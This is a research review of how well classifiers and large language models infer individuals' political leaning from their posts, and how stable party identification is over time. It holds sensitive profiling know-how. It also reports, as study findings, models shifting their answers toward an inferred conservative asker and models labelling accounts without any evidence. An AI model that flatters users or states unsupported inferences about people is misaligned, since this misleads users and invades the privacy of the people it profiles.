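It is hard to test fairly whether these models drift. A model trained on internet text up to a certain date has training data that covers how earlier controversies ended, and that data may include the politicians' tweets used in the test. Repeating Luu and colleagues' experiment on tweets from 2015 to 2020 would therefore make a recent model look steadier than it is. A fair test would need several years of posts written after the model's training ended, with labels from the same period. Volf and Simko write that their own models still need to be tested on future texts.

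## What language models infer from posts that are not about politics

Classifiers are least accurate on the majority of people, who seldom mention politics. For these people, a classifier has to infer political leaning from posts about subjects such as football, work or recipes. Researchers once needed labelled posts from many users to attempt this. Large language models (LLMs) can attempt it without labelled posts because their training text already links many tastes and turns of phrase to one party or the other.

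### British users with the political words removed

Kurnaz and Hale (2022), in *Top Gear or Black Mirror*, tested the idea with older kinds of classifier. They collected up to 3,200 tweets each from Twitter users who had shared their results from one of three voting-advice quizzes during the British general elections of 2015 and 2017. They labelled users right-leaning if their results matched the Conservatives better than Labour, and left-leaning if they matched Labour better. They kept the 1,760 users who wrote mostly in English and had at least 100 tweets, of whom 1,396 leaned left and 364 leaned right.

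To filter out political tweets, Kurnaz and Hale listed words that were at least four times as common during election periods as outside them. They removed ambiguous words by hand, added perennial political words such as "brexit" and "trump", and used a program to suggest words that appear in similar contexts. Any tweet containing one of the final 433 words counted as political, which left 3.66 million tweets. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, reduced these tweets to 150 topics. The classifiers estimated each user's leaning from that user's mixture of topics.

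Averaged over five random samples with equal numbers from the left and right, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.70 on non-political tweets and 0.81 on political ones. Using only the accounts that users followed, without any text, gave 0.78. Two of the ten most useful accounts had no obvious connection with politics, and the paper takes its title from them. Among right-leaning users, 35% followed Jeremy Clarkson, a former presenter of the car programme *Top Gear*, and 8% followed Charlie Brooker, who created the television series *Black Mirror*. Among left-leaning users, 15% followed Clarkson and 30% followed Brooker.

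A classifier can abstain from labeling a case when its confidence is low. It then gives fewer labels, but a larger share of them should be correct. Kurnaz and Hale measured this trade-off for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | F1 with every user labelled | Left unlabelled for an F1 of 0.90 | Left unlabelled for an F1 of 0.95 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political tweets | 0.85 | 27% | 41% |
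| Accounts followed | 0.86 | 23% | 41% |
| Non-political tweets | 0.77 | 56% | 97% |
| Non-political tweets and accounts followed | 0.85 | 36% | 47% |

The classifier for non-political tweets scored 1.00 when it left 97% of users unlabelled. The test used about 146 people, a fifth of the balanced sample of 728, so that score covers only four or five of them. Someone tossing a coin would label four people correctly one time in sixteen. The score of 0.90 is better evidence because it covers about 64 people, but Kurnaz and Hale chose the thresholds to reach target scores on the same users they were testing. The threshold for 0.90 was a probability of 0.51, so the classifier rated more than half of the test users as almost equally likely to lean either way.

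Balancing the sample also helps. In the original data, only 21% of users leaned right. If the classifier correctly classified 77% of the users on each side, only 47% of those it labelled right-leaning in that population would actually lean right.

Kurnaz and Hale's best classifier for political tweets did no better than chance on non-political ones, which complicates the idea that political habits of speech carry over into everyday posts. The everyday posts of left- and right-leaning users differed slightly, mostly in subject matter. Premier League football and, oddly, pollution leaned right, while gardening leaned left. Eight of the 150 topics were still political, including Brexit and Scottish independence, but Kurnaz and Hale consider these too few to explain the result.

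### Debate.org and Reddit

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the models no training examples. They used two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights anyone can download. For each text, the model had to choose whether the author was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

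Some of the texts came from Debate.org, a website where two people argue for and against a proposition. Lee and colleagues used 22,265 arguments written between 2007 and 2018 by the 3,511 users who had stated a party (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats). The person who started each debate had assigned it to one of 23 categories, and the study counted everything outside "Politics" as general.

Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues drew 1,000 people from each of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, in September 2024. They chose only commenters whose comments there averaged more upvotes than downvotes. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person, left out those in the two source forums, and joined each person's comments in each forum into a single text. GPT-4o sorted the forums into the 23 Debate.org categories. The resulting dataset has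 45,960 texts by 1,992 users.

On single texts, the models did not do much better than guessing, which would give an F1 score of 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. GPT-4o did better when it reported higher confidence, scoring about 0.5 on the texts where its confidence was lowest and above 0.8 where it was highest.

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of combining judgments of a user's texts into one label for the user. Suppose a model labels three of a user's texts Democratic with confidence 1, one Republican with confidence 4, and one Republican with confidence 5. A majority vote labels the user Democratic, by three to two. A confidence-weighted average labels the user Republican, because the Republican labels have 9 of the 12 points of confidence. The maximum-confidence method takes a vote among only the most confident judgments,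 here the single 5, and also gives Republican. It was the best method in 10 of 12 comparisons. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 scores, and its per-user rows use the maximum-confidence method.

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single texts on general topics | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Users, from general topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Users, from political topics | 0.750 | 0.829 |
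| Users, from general topics after a stricter removal of political text | 0.670 | 0.722 |

The gain on Reddit came from a few comments. The average user had written general texts in 21 forums, and the method kept 2.4 of them. The method does better because it finds the few revealing texts, and it has more chances to find them when a person posts often.

Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on the same data. On single general texts from Debate.org, the best of these did almost as well as GPT-4o (0.612 against 0.619). GPT-4o led by five to seven points on whole users, but part of that lead came from confidence ratings, which the study used only for the language models. Lee and colleagues say that the conventional classifiers don't produce such ratings, although logistic regression gives a probability with every label. When both kinds of model used a simple majority vote,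 GPT-4o led by only two to three points. The conventional classifiers were also fairly simple. Pelrine and colleagues had got their best results by fine-tuning neural language models, which Lee and colleagues did not try.

### Topics and words that reveal the most

Among general topics, those closest to politics revealed the most about users' political leaning. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 on users' texts about religion, almost as high as on politics itself, 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health. Economics and society were also revealing, while sports, music, fashion and films revealed the least. The two models ranked the topics similarly, and GPT-4o's scores by topic on the two websites had a correlation of 0.67. Scores were higher for topics whose texts resembled political texts and for topics whose users also took part in political debates. Many debates about religion were probably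 about abortion or school prayer, and labelling those is much like labelling political posts.

Lee and colleagues looked for revealing words by averaging GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained each word. The average was low for words such as "penny", "foods" and "car". It was high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate", and for some names and words from popular culture, including "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats wrote "Taylor Swift" and "Rivian", an electric-car maker, more often than Republicans did. But both sides used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so for these words GPT-4o must have used the surrounding text, which a list of partisan words can't do.

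The averages don't show that the cultural words accounted for the predictions, though. Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris on 10 September 2024, four days before Lee and colleagues drew their lists of popular posts, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had endorsed Trump in July. Some comments that named Swift or Tesla were presumably about the election. Repeating the test with those words deleted would show how much they contributed.

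### Whether the leaning was hidden

Lee and colleagues conclude that LLMs "can reliably infer hidden political alignment", but the people in the study had already signaled their leaning in public. The debaters had published their party, and the Reddit users had won approval in a partisan forum. Five of the researchers checked the Reddit labels by reading 50 comments from the two forums, and were right 85% of the time on average. That supports the labels for well-received partisans but is little evidence about people who would never comment in such a forum. The study included nobody without a party, and a model that must answer "Republican" or "Democratic" will be wrong about everyone who is neither.

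The general topics also contained a lot of political text. GPT-4o had put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/FOXNEWS under news, r/climateskeptics under science and r/Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy. To check for this, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to spot political text and removed whatever it flagged. The Reddit score fell from 0.799 to 0.722, losing about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The result is robust, as they say, in the sense that 0.722 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the classifier scored only 0.673 at spotting political text on Reddit, so some probably remained.

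The Debate.org arguments had been on the public web for years before the models were trained, sometimes close to a profile that named the author's party, so GPT-4o may have learned some authors' parties in training. This cannot explain the Reddit result, because most of those comments were probably written after both models had finished training. GPT-4o did better on Reddit than on Debate.org.

Scores are similar where researchers made a serious attempt to remove political text. The score was 0.70 for the British quiz-takers, and GPT-4o scored 0.67 on Debate.org and 0.72 on Reddit. At these scores, about three in ten labels are wrong, in samples split evenly between two sides and limited to people who cared enough about politics to take a quiz, state a party or join a forum.

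### Survey labels and other countries

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) used people who had described their own politics in a 2018 survey by Mosleh and colleagues. Most came from outside the United States, and 43% of all participants were in Britain. Of the 1,901 accounts, 1,384 were still active. The team gave GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, only each account's name and let them look up the profile on the web. The models could therefore use political posts as well as other ones, which should have made the task easier.

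The models predicted political leaning less accurately than age, gender or social class. GPT-4o correctly labelled more than half of the users as liberal, moderate or conservative, and o3 fewer than half. Alizadeh and colleagues consider 50% accuracy well above chance because there were three classes. But they had merged three of the survey's five answers, from "somewhat liberal" to "somewhat conservative", into "moderate", so labelling everyone a moderate might well have been more accurate than either model. The labels were also about seven years old by the time of the test.

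The models also gave answers when they had almost no information. Alizadeh and colleagues created 48 artificial accounts, with tweets that GPT-4o wrote to suit an assigned age, sex, class and leaning, and X suspended 21 of them. A suspended account shows only a name and a picture. The models still labelled the leaning of those accounts, and no less accurately than for the accounts whose tweets they could read. With so few accounts, this proves little about accuracy, but it does show that a model can give an answer without having found evidence for it.

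Party is even harder to infer where there are more than two. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) inferred party preference, in five classes, from the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians who had filled in a questionnaire. Facebook chooses advertisements partly from what a person does there, so they can carry some of the same signal as posts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the right class for 41.6% of users, with an F1 score of 0.26. Guessing at random in proportion to national figures would have been right for 20%. But those figures fitted this sample badly, and always guessing the most common answer nationally would have been right for only 3% of participants. A fairer baseline is to always guess the most common answer among the participants, and Gemini's margin over that is probably smaller.

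Chen and colleagues also compared six models with six human judges on 100 short browsing sessions. The judges identified the user's party correctly 25% of the time on average, compared with 25% for GPT-5, 26% for GPT-4o and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 100 sessions, these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were clearly better than GPT-4o at identifying a user's gender (about 75% against 60%), but not clearly better on politics, perhaps because a few minutes of advertisements contain little about politics.

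The models used in these studies all date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been surpassed. Newer models may well be better at picking out the few revealing comments in a long history, but they cannot infer a leaning from posts that contain no trace of one.

Chatbots can also infer political leaning without being asked. The 2025 study *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* used ChatGPT's memory and custom-instruction features to give it remarks by invented people, without stating their politics. ChatGPT's later answers matched the political views that the remarks implied.

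### When a model's slant affects its labels

Language models usually score left of centre on political questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave three sets of political questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left on each set. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of 1,540 questions from American surveys. The answers moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, so a measured slant depends partly on who seems to be asking. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), some tests put xAI's Grok on the left, while one found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

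A model's slant could affect its labels even if it left overall accuracy unchanged. For example, a group might contain 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, of whom 40 on each side write nothing that reveals their politics. A model that labels the other 120 correctly and splits its guesses evenly on the remaining 80 will be wrong about 20 liberals and 20 conservatives. A model that labels the same 120 correctly but answers "liberal" whenever it has no evidence will be wrong about 40 conservatives and no liberals. Both are 80% accurate, but a pollster who used the second would report that 30% of the group was conservative instead of 50%.

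In the survey sample, Alizadeh and colleagues found that GPT-4o was significantly less accurate on conservatives than on liberals or moderates, while its accuracy at inferring age, gender and class did not depend on a person's politics. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers told models to answer as people with extreme political views. The models' overall accuracy at spotting harmful content barely changed, but their judgments of which content was harmful shifted with the assigned views. On a task about political targets, they tended to defend their assigned perspective and play down the harm in opposing views. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that such patterns differ from the scattered disagreements of human labellers and are easy to miss when a study reports only accuracy or an average F1 score.

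The direction of the errors is hard to predict. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models label news articles as left, centre or right. They subtracted the number of errors to the left from the number to the right and divided by the total number of errors, so +1 means every error went right and −1 means every error went left. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

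| Topic of the articles | GPT | Gemini | Qwen | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | 0.48* | 0.15* | 0.23* | 0.20* |
| Race and racism | −0.09 | −0.61* | −0.52* | −0.49* |
| Immigration | 0.23* | −0.12* | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| LGBT | 0.27* | −0.21* | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Abortion | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

When GPT misjudged articles about elections, it rated them too far right 74% of the time, while Gemini's errors on articles about race were too far left about 80% of the time. Three of the four models usually erred in opposite directions on the two topics, so no single slant can explain their errors.

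The counting rule is also flawed because, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, it counts a right-wing article labelled "centre" as an error to the left but does not count a left-wing article labelled "centre" as an error to the right. Gemini chose "centre" more often than the other models did, which would push its figures to the left regardless of any political bias in the model.

Models don't agree well with reference labels on news articles, even though these are political texts and far longer than most posts. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average F1 score, 0.46, of the models that rated articles on a three-way scale. GPT-5 scored 0.45 and Grok 4 scored 0.40, while guessing would give about 0.33.

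Some model errors come from learned shortcuts rather than political slant. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) measured how strongly a news article's sentiment towards a topic was linked to the ideology that readers and models saw in it. For articles about elections and campaigns, the link was statistically significant for a GPT model (0.034) and a Llama model (0.056), but not for human readers (0.016). After the researchers trained the GPT model further on human labels, the link fell to 0.009. They suspect that the original models had absorbed an association from years when those topics were more polarised. A model can therefore apply an old political divide to new text, much as a classifier does with old hashtags.

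Models can also slant for or against parties in particular countries. Another paper called *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) recorded nine models' reactions to 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. The study measured which posts the models supported, not how well they labelled the people who wrote them, but a user who wants labels for people outside the United States would have reason to check both.

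### A partisan direction inside a model

Researchers have also looked for political leaning in the long lists of numbers that each layer of an LLM computes as it processes a text. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports that ideology has a consistent and fairly simple structure in these lists, and uses that structure to adjust a model's labels to the viewpoint of a particular human labeller.

Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) gives the most detailed account. It covers Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the smaller of the two models that Lee and colleagues used. Tam took 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023 and asked the model for each author's party, which it got right 64.4% of the time. Tam then recorded the 4,096 numbers that each of the model's 32 layers produced for each tweet, and trained a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict the party from those numbers.

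In the earliest layers, the probe's AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70, not far above guessing. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and reached 0.945 in the later layers. If the scores for the two parties form bell curves, an AUC of 0.945 would mean an accuracy of roughly 85%, so the model's internal numbers held much more information about party than its answers did. Tam suggests that part of the gap arises because many tweets have no partisan content. A probe can score these near the middle, but the model has to name a party.

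The probe's weights define a direction in the space of those 4,096 numbers, with Republican tweets towards one end and Democratic tweets towards the other. To test whether the model uses this direction when it writes, Tam changed the numbers at layer 18 while the model completed 150 sentences on contested subjects. Pushing them one way made it write that a higher minimum wage would benefit workers, citing the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, while pushing them the other way made it write that the policy would cost families money, citing the libertarian Cato Institute. Some completions contained invented quotations from real politicians. When Tam removed the direction, some completions still leaned left, and one, on public health insurance, leaned right. Tam suggests that the slant may be spread through the model, or that one direction doesn't capture all of it.

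Tam describes partisan bias as part of how models encode information about their users. The experiment supports a narrower claim because the probe was trained on politicians' tweets. It doesn't show whether the same direction separates ordinary people by political leaning when they write about gardening or football, and Kurnaz and Hale's classifier for political tweets failed on that kind of text. The 0.945 score may also be somewhat high for politicians if tweets by the same member of Congress were in both the training and test data.

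## How stable a person's politics is in repeated observation

A correct label can become wrong if the person's politics change. Panel surveys, which interview the same people several times, measure how often this happens. Comparing the totals of separate polls can't, because the totals could stay stable while equal numbers of voters switched parties in each direction. This limits what can be learned about individuals from Ebanks (2026), *Partisan preferences remain stable as decisive voters remain persuadable*, which compared six surveys of American registered voters from November 2020 to December 2025, a period that included the attack on the Capitol, the end of the national right to abortion and Trump's return to office. Nearly all the panels described here are American, so they mostly track movement between two parties.

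### How many people change party

Pew Research Center's *Voters rarely switch parties but recent shifts further educational racial divergence* (2020) is based on five interviews with the same 11,077 registered voters between September 2018 and July 2020. Of those who identified with or leaned toward the Republicans at the start, 9% were on the Democratic side at the end, and the same share of Democrats had moved the other way. Nearly nine in ten voters ended on the side where they began, but only about eight in ten were on that side in all five interviews, so almost one in ten had left and come back.

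More people change over longer periods and when independents are counted separately. Bock and Schnabel's *Visualizing Partisan Identification Switching in the General Social Survey Panel, 2016–2020* (2021) compared the answers that the same Americans gave in 2016 and 2020. Their Good Authority article, *More Americans than usual have been changing parties*, reports that about 70% of Democrats and Republicans kept their party, 10% joined the other one and 15% became independents. More than half of the 2016 independents had joined a party by 2020. Bock and Schnabel found markedly less switching in the survey's 2008–2012 panel.

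When asked about their party identification, Americans now most often call themselves independents. Jones (2026), in *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*, reports that the share reached a record 45% in 2025, although most independents say they lean toward a party. A Democrat who starts to call herself an independent leaning Democratic will be recorded as having changed if the researcher counts leaners as independents, but not if the researcher counts them as partisans.

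Some political scientists think independents who lean toward a party are partisans who avoid the name out of embarrassment. Tolkin tested this with eight waves of interviews in *Reluctant Partisans, not Undercover Partisans*. Petrova (2026), in *Frustration, not fear of judgment, drives the rise of independent voters*, reports that 1,293 of the 4,941 participants (26%) were partisans in at least one interview and independents in another between October 2016 and November 2022. People tended to drop the party's name after they came to like the party or its presidential candidate less. A growing reluctance to discuss politics with opponents did not predict the change. Leaners can also judge their side differently from people who identify with the party. Clement (2026), in *Independents aren't just undercover partisans after all*, reports that Trump's approval among Republican-leaning independents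 fell from 76% in February 2025 to 52% in July 2026, when 81% of Republicans still approved of him.

### The case for slow change

The best evidence for stability comes from Green and Platzman's *Partisan Stability During Turbulent Times* (2022), which used three American panels that together ran from 2011 to 2020. The panels recorded party identification on a seven-point scale from −3 (strong Democrat) to +3 (strong Republican). About half of the participants gave the same answer every time. In the largest panel, answers from late 2011 correlated at 0.86 with answers from about seven years later. Only 12.5% of those who answered every wave drifted by a point or more over the whole period.

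Some of the remaining movement is error, such as a careless answer or a hesitation between "weak" and "strong". Green and Platzman separated error from change by assuming that each answer y is the person's true position plus a random error, and that each true position depends on the one before. With three interviews, the effect of the second true position on the third is

β = Cov(y₁, y₃) / Cov(y₁, y₂)

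The correction removes the errors because an error in the first interview is unrelated to errors in the later ones. In the main comparisons, an earlier interview accounted for 89% of the variation between people in the next interview before the correction and 95% after it.

From these results they estimated that true party identification in one year accounts for 97.5% of its variation a year later. Compounded annually, that figure falls to 90% after four years, 82% after eight, and 20% after 63, which is about the remaining life expectancy of an 18-year-old man. The lifetime figure is far less certain than the others because no panel lasted longer than about eight years. Compounding also assumes that people's changes never reverse. Green and Platzman fitted a curve to the loss over time, which flattens as the gap between interviews grows and would put the 63-year figure at about 76%.

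The correlation between two measurements can also be high when some people have switched sides, which is the change that matters most to a two-way classifier. Suppose one person in 20 switches from leaning toward one party to leaning toward the other, a shift of two points, and nobody else changes. On a scale with the spread that Green and Platzman found, the correlation would still be about 0.98, but 5% of the original labels would be wrong.

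### Who moves

How stable a person's politics is depends heavily on age. In *Partisan Orientations over the Long Haul*, Jennings and Markus (2014) analysed interviews from 1965, 1973 and 1982 with Americans who were in their last year of high school in 1965, and with their parents. The younger generation's party attachments were weaker than their parents' throughout, but became much more stable between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties. A label based on a student's posts is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than one based on her parents' posts.

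Stability also varies with how strongly a person is attached to a party. In a national panel covering the 2000, 2002 and 2004 elections, independents who leaned toward a party were more likely to change party identification than people who called themselves weak Democrats or weak Republicans, according to an analysis published by the think tank Third Way.

Some groups also switch parties more than others during a realignment. Between 2018 and 2020, 12% of white Democrats without a college degree moved to the Republicans, while 6% of white Republicans without a degree moved the other way. Among white graduates, 8% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats switched. The highest rate Pew Research Center reports is for nonwhite Republicans, 21% of whom had become Democrats or leaned that way. A classifier that has learned to infer party from signs of education or ethnicity therefore relies on a relationship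 that is changing.

People who change party follow politics less than others. In the same panel, 61% of consistent Republicans and 63% of consistent Democrats followed politics most of the time, compared with 36% and 41% of those who had changed. Consistent partisans also talked about politics more often, so they probably post about it more. If so, classifiers are most accurate for the users whose leaning is most stable, and the majority, who post little about politics, are both harder to label and more likely to change party.

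Panels probably understate this movement. In the panel with the most consistent sampling, Green and Platzman found that younger, poorer, nonwhite and less educated participants missed more interviews. Some of these groups also change party more often. In all three panels, the most changeable quarter of those who had missed an interview varied more than the most changeable quarter of those who had not.

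People change how they vote more often than they change party. Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump's Victory in 2024* uses a panel of about 9,000 adults followed from 2020. About a quarter of eligible adults made a different choice in 2024 than in 2020, counting not voting as a choice. Trump kept 85% of his 2020 voters, according to CNN's Edwards-Levy. Baptist News Global reported that Harris kept 79% of Biden's, while 15% did not vote and 6% chose Trump or another candidate. When a stored "Biden voter" label failed to predict a vote for Harris, the person was therefore more than twice as likely to have stayed home as to have voted for someone else.

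### Ideology and mixed views

Party and ideology need not change together. Green and Platzman note that researchers have long found party attachments unusually stable compared with other political attitudes. But the parties' positions have changed. Before the 1990s, for example, views on gun rights and immigration had little to do with party, and now the parties are far apart on both. A lifelong Republican may have adopted the party's newer positions or may disagree with them. Political scientists dispute how often people change party to suit their views and how often they change their views to suit their party.

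Researchers dispute how well party and ideology predict people's opinions on particular issues. *Neither influence nor selection* describes one group that finds deep and growing divisions between Democrats and Republicans across most of the population. Another group accepts that the parties are divided but doubts that the division organises most people's attitudes.

A person's views can reasonably be mixed, because a view on taxes doesn't logically imply a view on abortion. The two go together because parties have combined them, and someone who pays little attention to politics may never learn the combination. People also call themselves "conservative" or "moderate" for reasons other than policy, as the retired teacher in Oklahoma does.

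How much a single left-right score loses depends on how closely people's answers to different policy questions are linked. If k questions all have a correlation of r with each other, the best single score accounts for this share of the variation in the answers:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If answers to ten questions have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, which might describe politicians, one score captures 64% of the differences between people's answers. If the correlation is 0.2, it captures 28%.

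A score near the middle is especially hard to interpret. One person may give cautious answers to four questions, while another is firmly left on two and firmly right on the other two. Both average zero and would be called moderate. If the second person posts about health care in March and immigration in October, a classifier may move her from left to right even though she has not changed her mind. Fagni and Cresci encountered this problem in Italy, where many users' ideas matched more than one party's. They argue that human readers would also struggle to label people who post contradictory political content.

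People do change their minds on single issues. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, a poster states an opinion and credits any comment that alters it. Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022), in *The language of opinion change on social media*, identified 46,046 posts there on social and political questions, and in 20,239 of them (44%) the poster credited at least one comment. These posters had invited objections, and a credit may mark a small concession, so the figure does not apply to the public. The odds that a given comment would earn credit were about 13% to 15% lower if the poster was active in left-wing or right-wing forums. Labels based on forum membership may therefore select people who are harder to persuade.

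### Reddit users who declare more than one side

Reddit also shows what people declare in public over many years. Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens (2022), in *Classification without (Proper) Representation*, searched English comments from December 2005 to December 2019 and identified political users in three ways. Some users displayed a political tag, called flair, beside their names. Others had stated a side in a comment, and a program found them by matching phrases such as "I only vote Republican". The largest group took part in one side's forums, and the researchers excluded anyone active on both.

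They then trained a RoBERTa model on each group and tested each model on all three. The models read up to 20 randomly chosen comments per user, excluding any that revealed the user's label. The last three columns show each model's AUC.

| Users tested | Conservatives | Liberals | Trained on flair | Trained on stated side | Trained on forums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flair | 12,185 | 4,266 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
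| Stated side | 12,542 | 17,961 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Forums | 343,773 | 183,102 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| All | 368,500 | 205,329 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Whether political Reddit users seem to lean left or right depends on how their politics is defined. Conservatives make up 74% of users with flair, 65% of those in partisan forums and 41% of those who stated a side. Fewer than half of the users with flair or a stated side were also active in the partisan forums. The classifiers' best overall AUC, 0.60, is very low, though 20 random comments are not much evidence. None of the classifiers became much more precise when limited to its most confident labels, so abstention would not have helped much.

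Alkiek and colleagues also found 5,524 users who had declared opposite sides within 90 days, by flair or in a comment. They are a small share of all political users, but would be nearly 12% of those with flair or a stated side. They wrote 266 comments a month, compared with 82 for ordinary political users, and became common around the 2016 election. Their comments received a far more even mix of upvotes and downvotes. Suspended or deleted accounts made up 29% of the group, compared with 21% of non-political users.

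The researchers call them "two-faced actors" and conclude that they are probably provocateurs. That may be true of many of them, but there are other possible explanations. A program that matches phrases will sometimes mistake a joke for a declaration, and this is more likely to happen to someone who comments three times as often. The forums where these users were most active also include r/ModelUSGov, a mock government whose players join parties as part of the game.

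Changes of side look more sincere when they happen slowly. Alkiek and colleagues found 2,076 users who declared the opposite side at least a year after their first declaration, and only 17.5% of these accounts had been suspended or deleted. Of these users, 56% went from conservative to liberal and 44% went the other way. This does not show that conservatives are more likely to switch, because the data contained nearly twice as many conservatives as liberals.

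The rate of change was 2.8% for users who had stated a side, 1.6% for those with flair and 0.2% for forum members. These rates are much lower than those from the panels, but they don't show that Reddit users are more loyal, because panel members are all asked again, while a Reddit user who changes sides without announcing it goes unnoticed. The rate for forum members is also low partly because the researchers had removed people active on both sides.

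Alkiek and colleagues tried to predict these changes from six months of earlier behaviour, pairing each person who changed with a similar user who did not. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 65, where guessing would give 50. Its inputs included how each user's side had been identified, and users who stated a side changed 14 times as often as forum members, so this difference may explain part of the score. Separate classifiers for conservatives and liberals scored 45 and 48, worse than guessing.

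### Tracing users through a campaign

Some researchers estimate a leaning for each user at several points in time instead of waiting for a declaration. Manickam, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *IdeoTrace*, followed 47,508 Twitter users from 1 September 2016 to Election Day on 8 November. Each had shared at least four articles from a set of 258 news sites in every two-week period. The model estimates the probability that user j shares an article from site i in period t as

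p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵢ · cⱼₜ + μᵢₜ + νⱼₜ))

where wᵢ is the site's ideology, cⱼₜ is the user's ideology in that period, μᵢₜ is the site's popularity and νⱼₜ is how active the user is. The site's ideology stays fixed, so any change in the mix of left-wing and right-wing sites a person shares appears as a change in the person. The fitting procedure also discourages sudden jumps and keeps users who retweet each other close together.

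By Election Day, the average liberal and the average conservative were 3.4% further apart than in early September. Manickam and colleagues conclude that both sides became more polarised. Their estimates for the sites agreed well with outside ratings (rank correlation 0.87). They had no independent information about the users, so they used the model's own estimates to average the scores of the sites each person shared, and treated that average as the person's true ideology. This check, which gave a correlation of 0.97, is close to comparing the model with itself.

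A shift of 3.4% over ten weeks could come from a change in people's views or in the topics being shared. If a story about Clinton's emails ran mainly on conservative sites, conservatives who shared it would move to the right in the model without becoming more conservative. The popularity term can't remove this effect, because it raises a site's chances of being shared equally for everyone. If a site became more partisan as the election approached, its readers would also appear more partisan in the model.

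The fitting procedure could also produce some of the movement. It pulls each user's estimate toward zero, but less strongly when there is more evidence. If people shared articles from more sites as Election Day approached, their estimates would move away from zero even if the balance of what they shared stayed the same. IdeoTrace was better than a version with fixed user ideology at predicting which sites unseen users would share (F1 of 0.41 against 0.33). But the fixed version also lacked the retweet network, so the test can't show that tracing change over time produced the improvement.

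The panel surveys give a reason to doubt that views changed much in ten weeks. In one study that Green and Platzman cite, an event that moved a person's party identification by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale had an effect of only 0.04 points after four months and 0.01 after eight. Longer periods leave more room for real change. Manickam and colleagues cite a study by Garimella and others that measured a 10% to 20% rise in polarisation on Twitter over eight years, based on the accounts people retweeted and the hashtags they used. Both can also change with the topics people discuss.

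To distinguish a change in users' views from a change in the topics they post about, researchers would have to survey the same users at the beginning and end of a campaign and compare their answers with the estimates from their posts. They would also have to consider who was reading those posts. Schulz, Guess and colleagues (2020) argue in *(Mis)representing Ideology on Twitter* that social influence shapes the politics people express on the platform. A user who begins to share conservative articles after gaining conservative followers may therefore hold the same views as before.

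## What goes wrong when a predicted leaning is stored as a fact

A classifier estimates a person's leaning on a given day from a given set of posts. Once someone copies that estimate into a database column headed "political leaning", later users see only the word "conservative" or "liberal". The worked examples show the size of several resulting errors, using illustrative round numbers that do not describe any real classifier.

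### Two labels for people with three answers

Suppose that 10,000 accounts include 2,500 conservatives, 3,500 liberals and 4,000 people who are neither. A classifier with only two labels correctly labels 80% of the conservatives and liberals, and it labels half of the others conservative and half liberal.

| Actual leaning | Labelled conservative | Labelled liberal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative (2,500) | 2,000 | 500 |
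| Liberal (3,500) | 700 | 2,800 |
| Neither (4,000) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 4,700 | 5,300 |

Only 2,000 of the 4,700 accounts labelled conservative, or 43%, belong to conservatives. A test that left out the 4,000 people who are neither conservative nor liberal would still show 80% accuracy, and most published tests do leave such people out. Even a classifier that never confused conservatives with liberals would label 4,500 accounts conservative and be right about only 56% of them, because it cannot label anyone "neither".

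### Rare groups

Precision also falls when the group of interest is small. Suppose that 5% of users support a minor party. A classifier finds 90% of them (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and correctly passes over 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 10,000 users it flags 450 of the 500 supporters and 950 of the 9,500 others, so only 32% of the people it flags support the party. If p is the group's share of all users, then

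precision = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Perfect sensitivity would raise the precision only to 34%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 83%, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger number of people outside the group.

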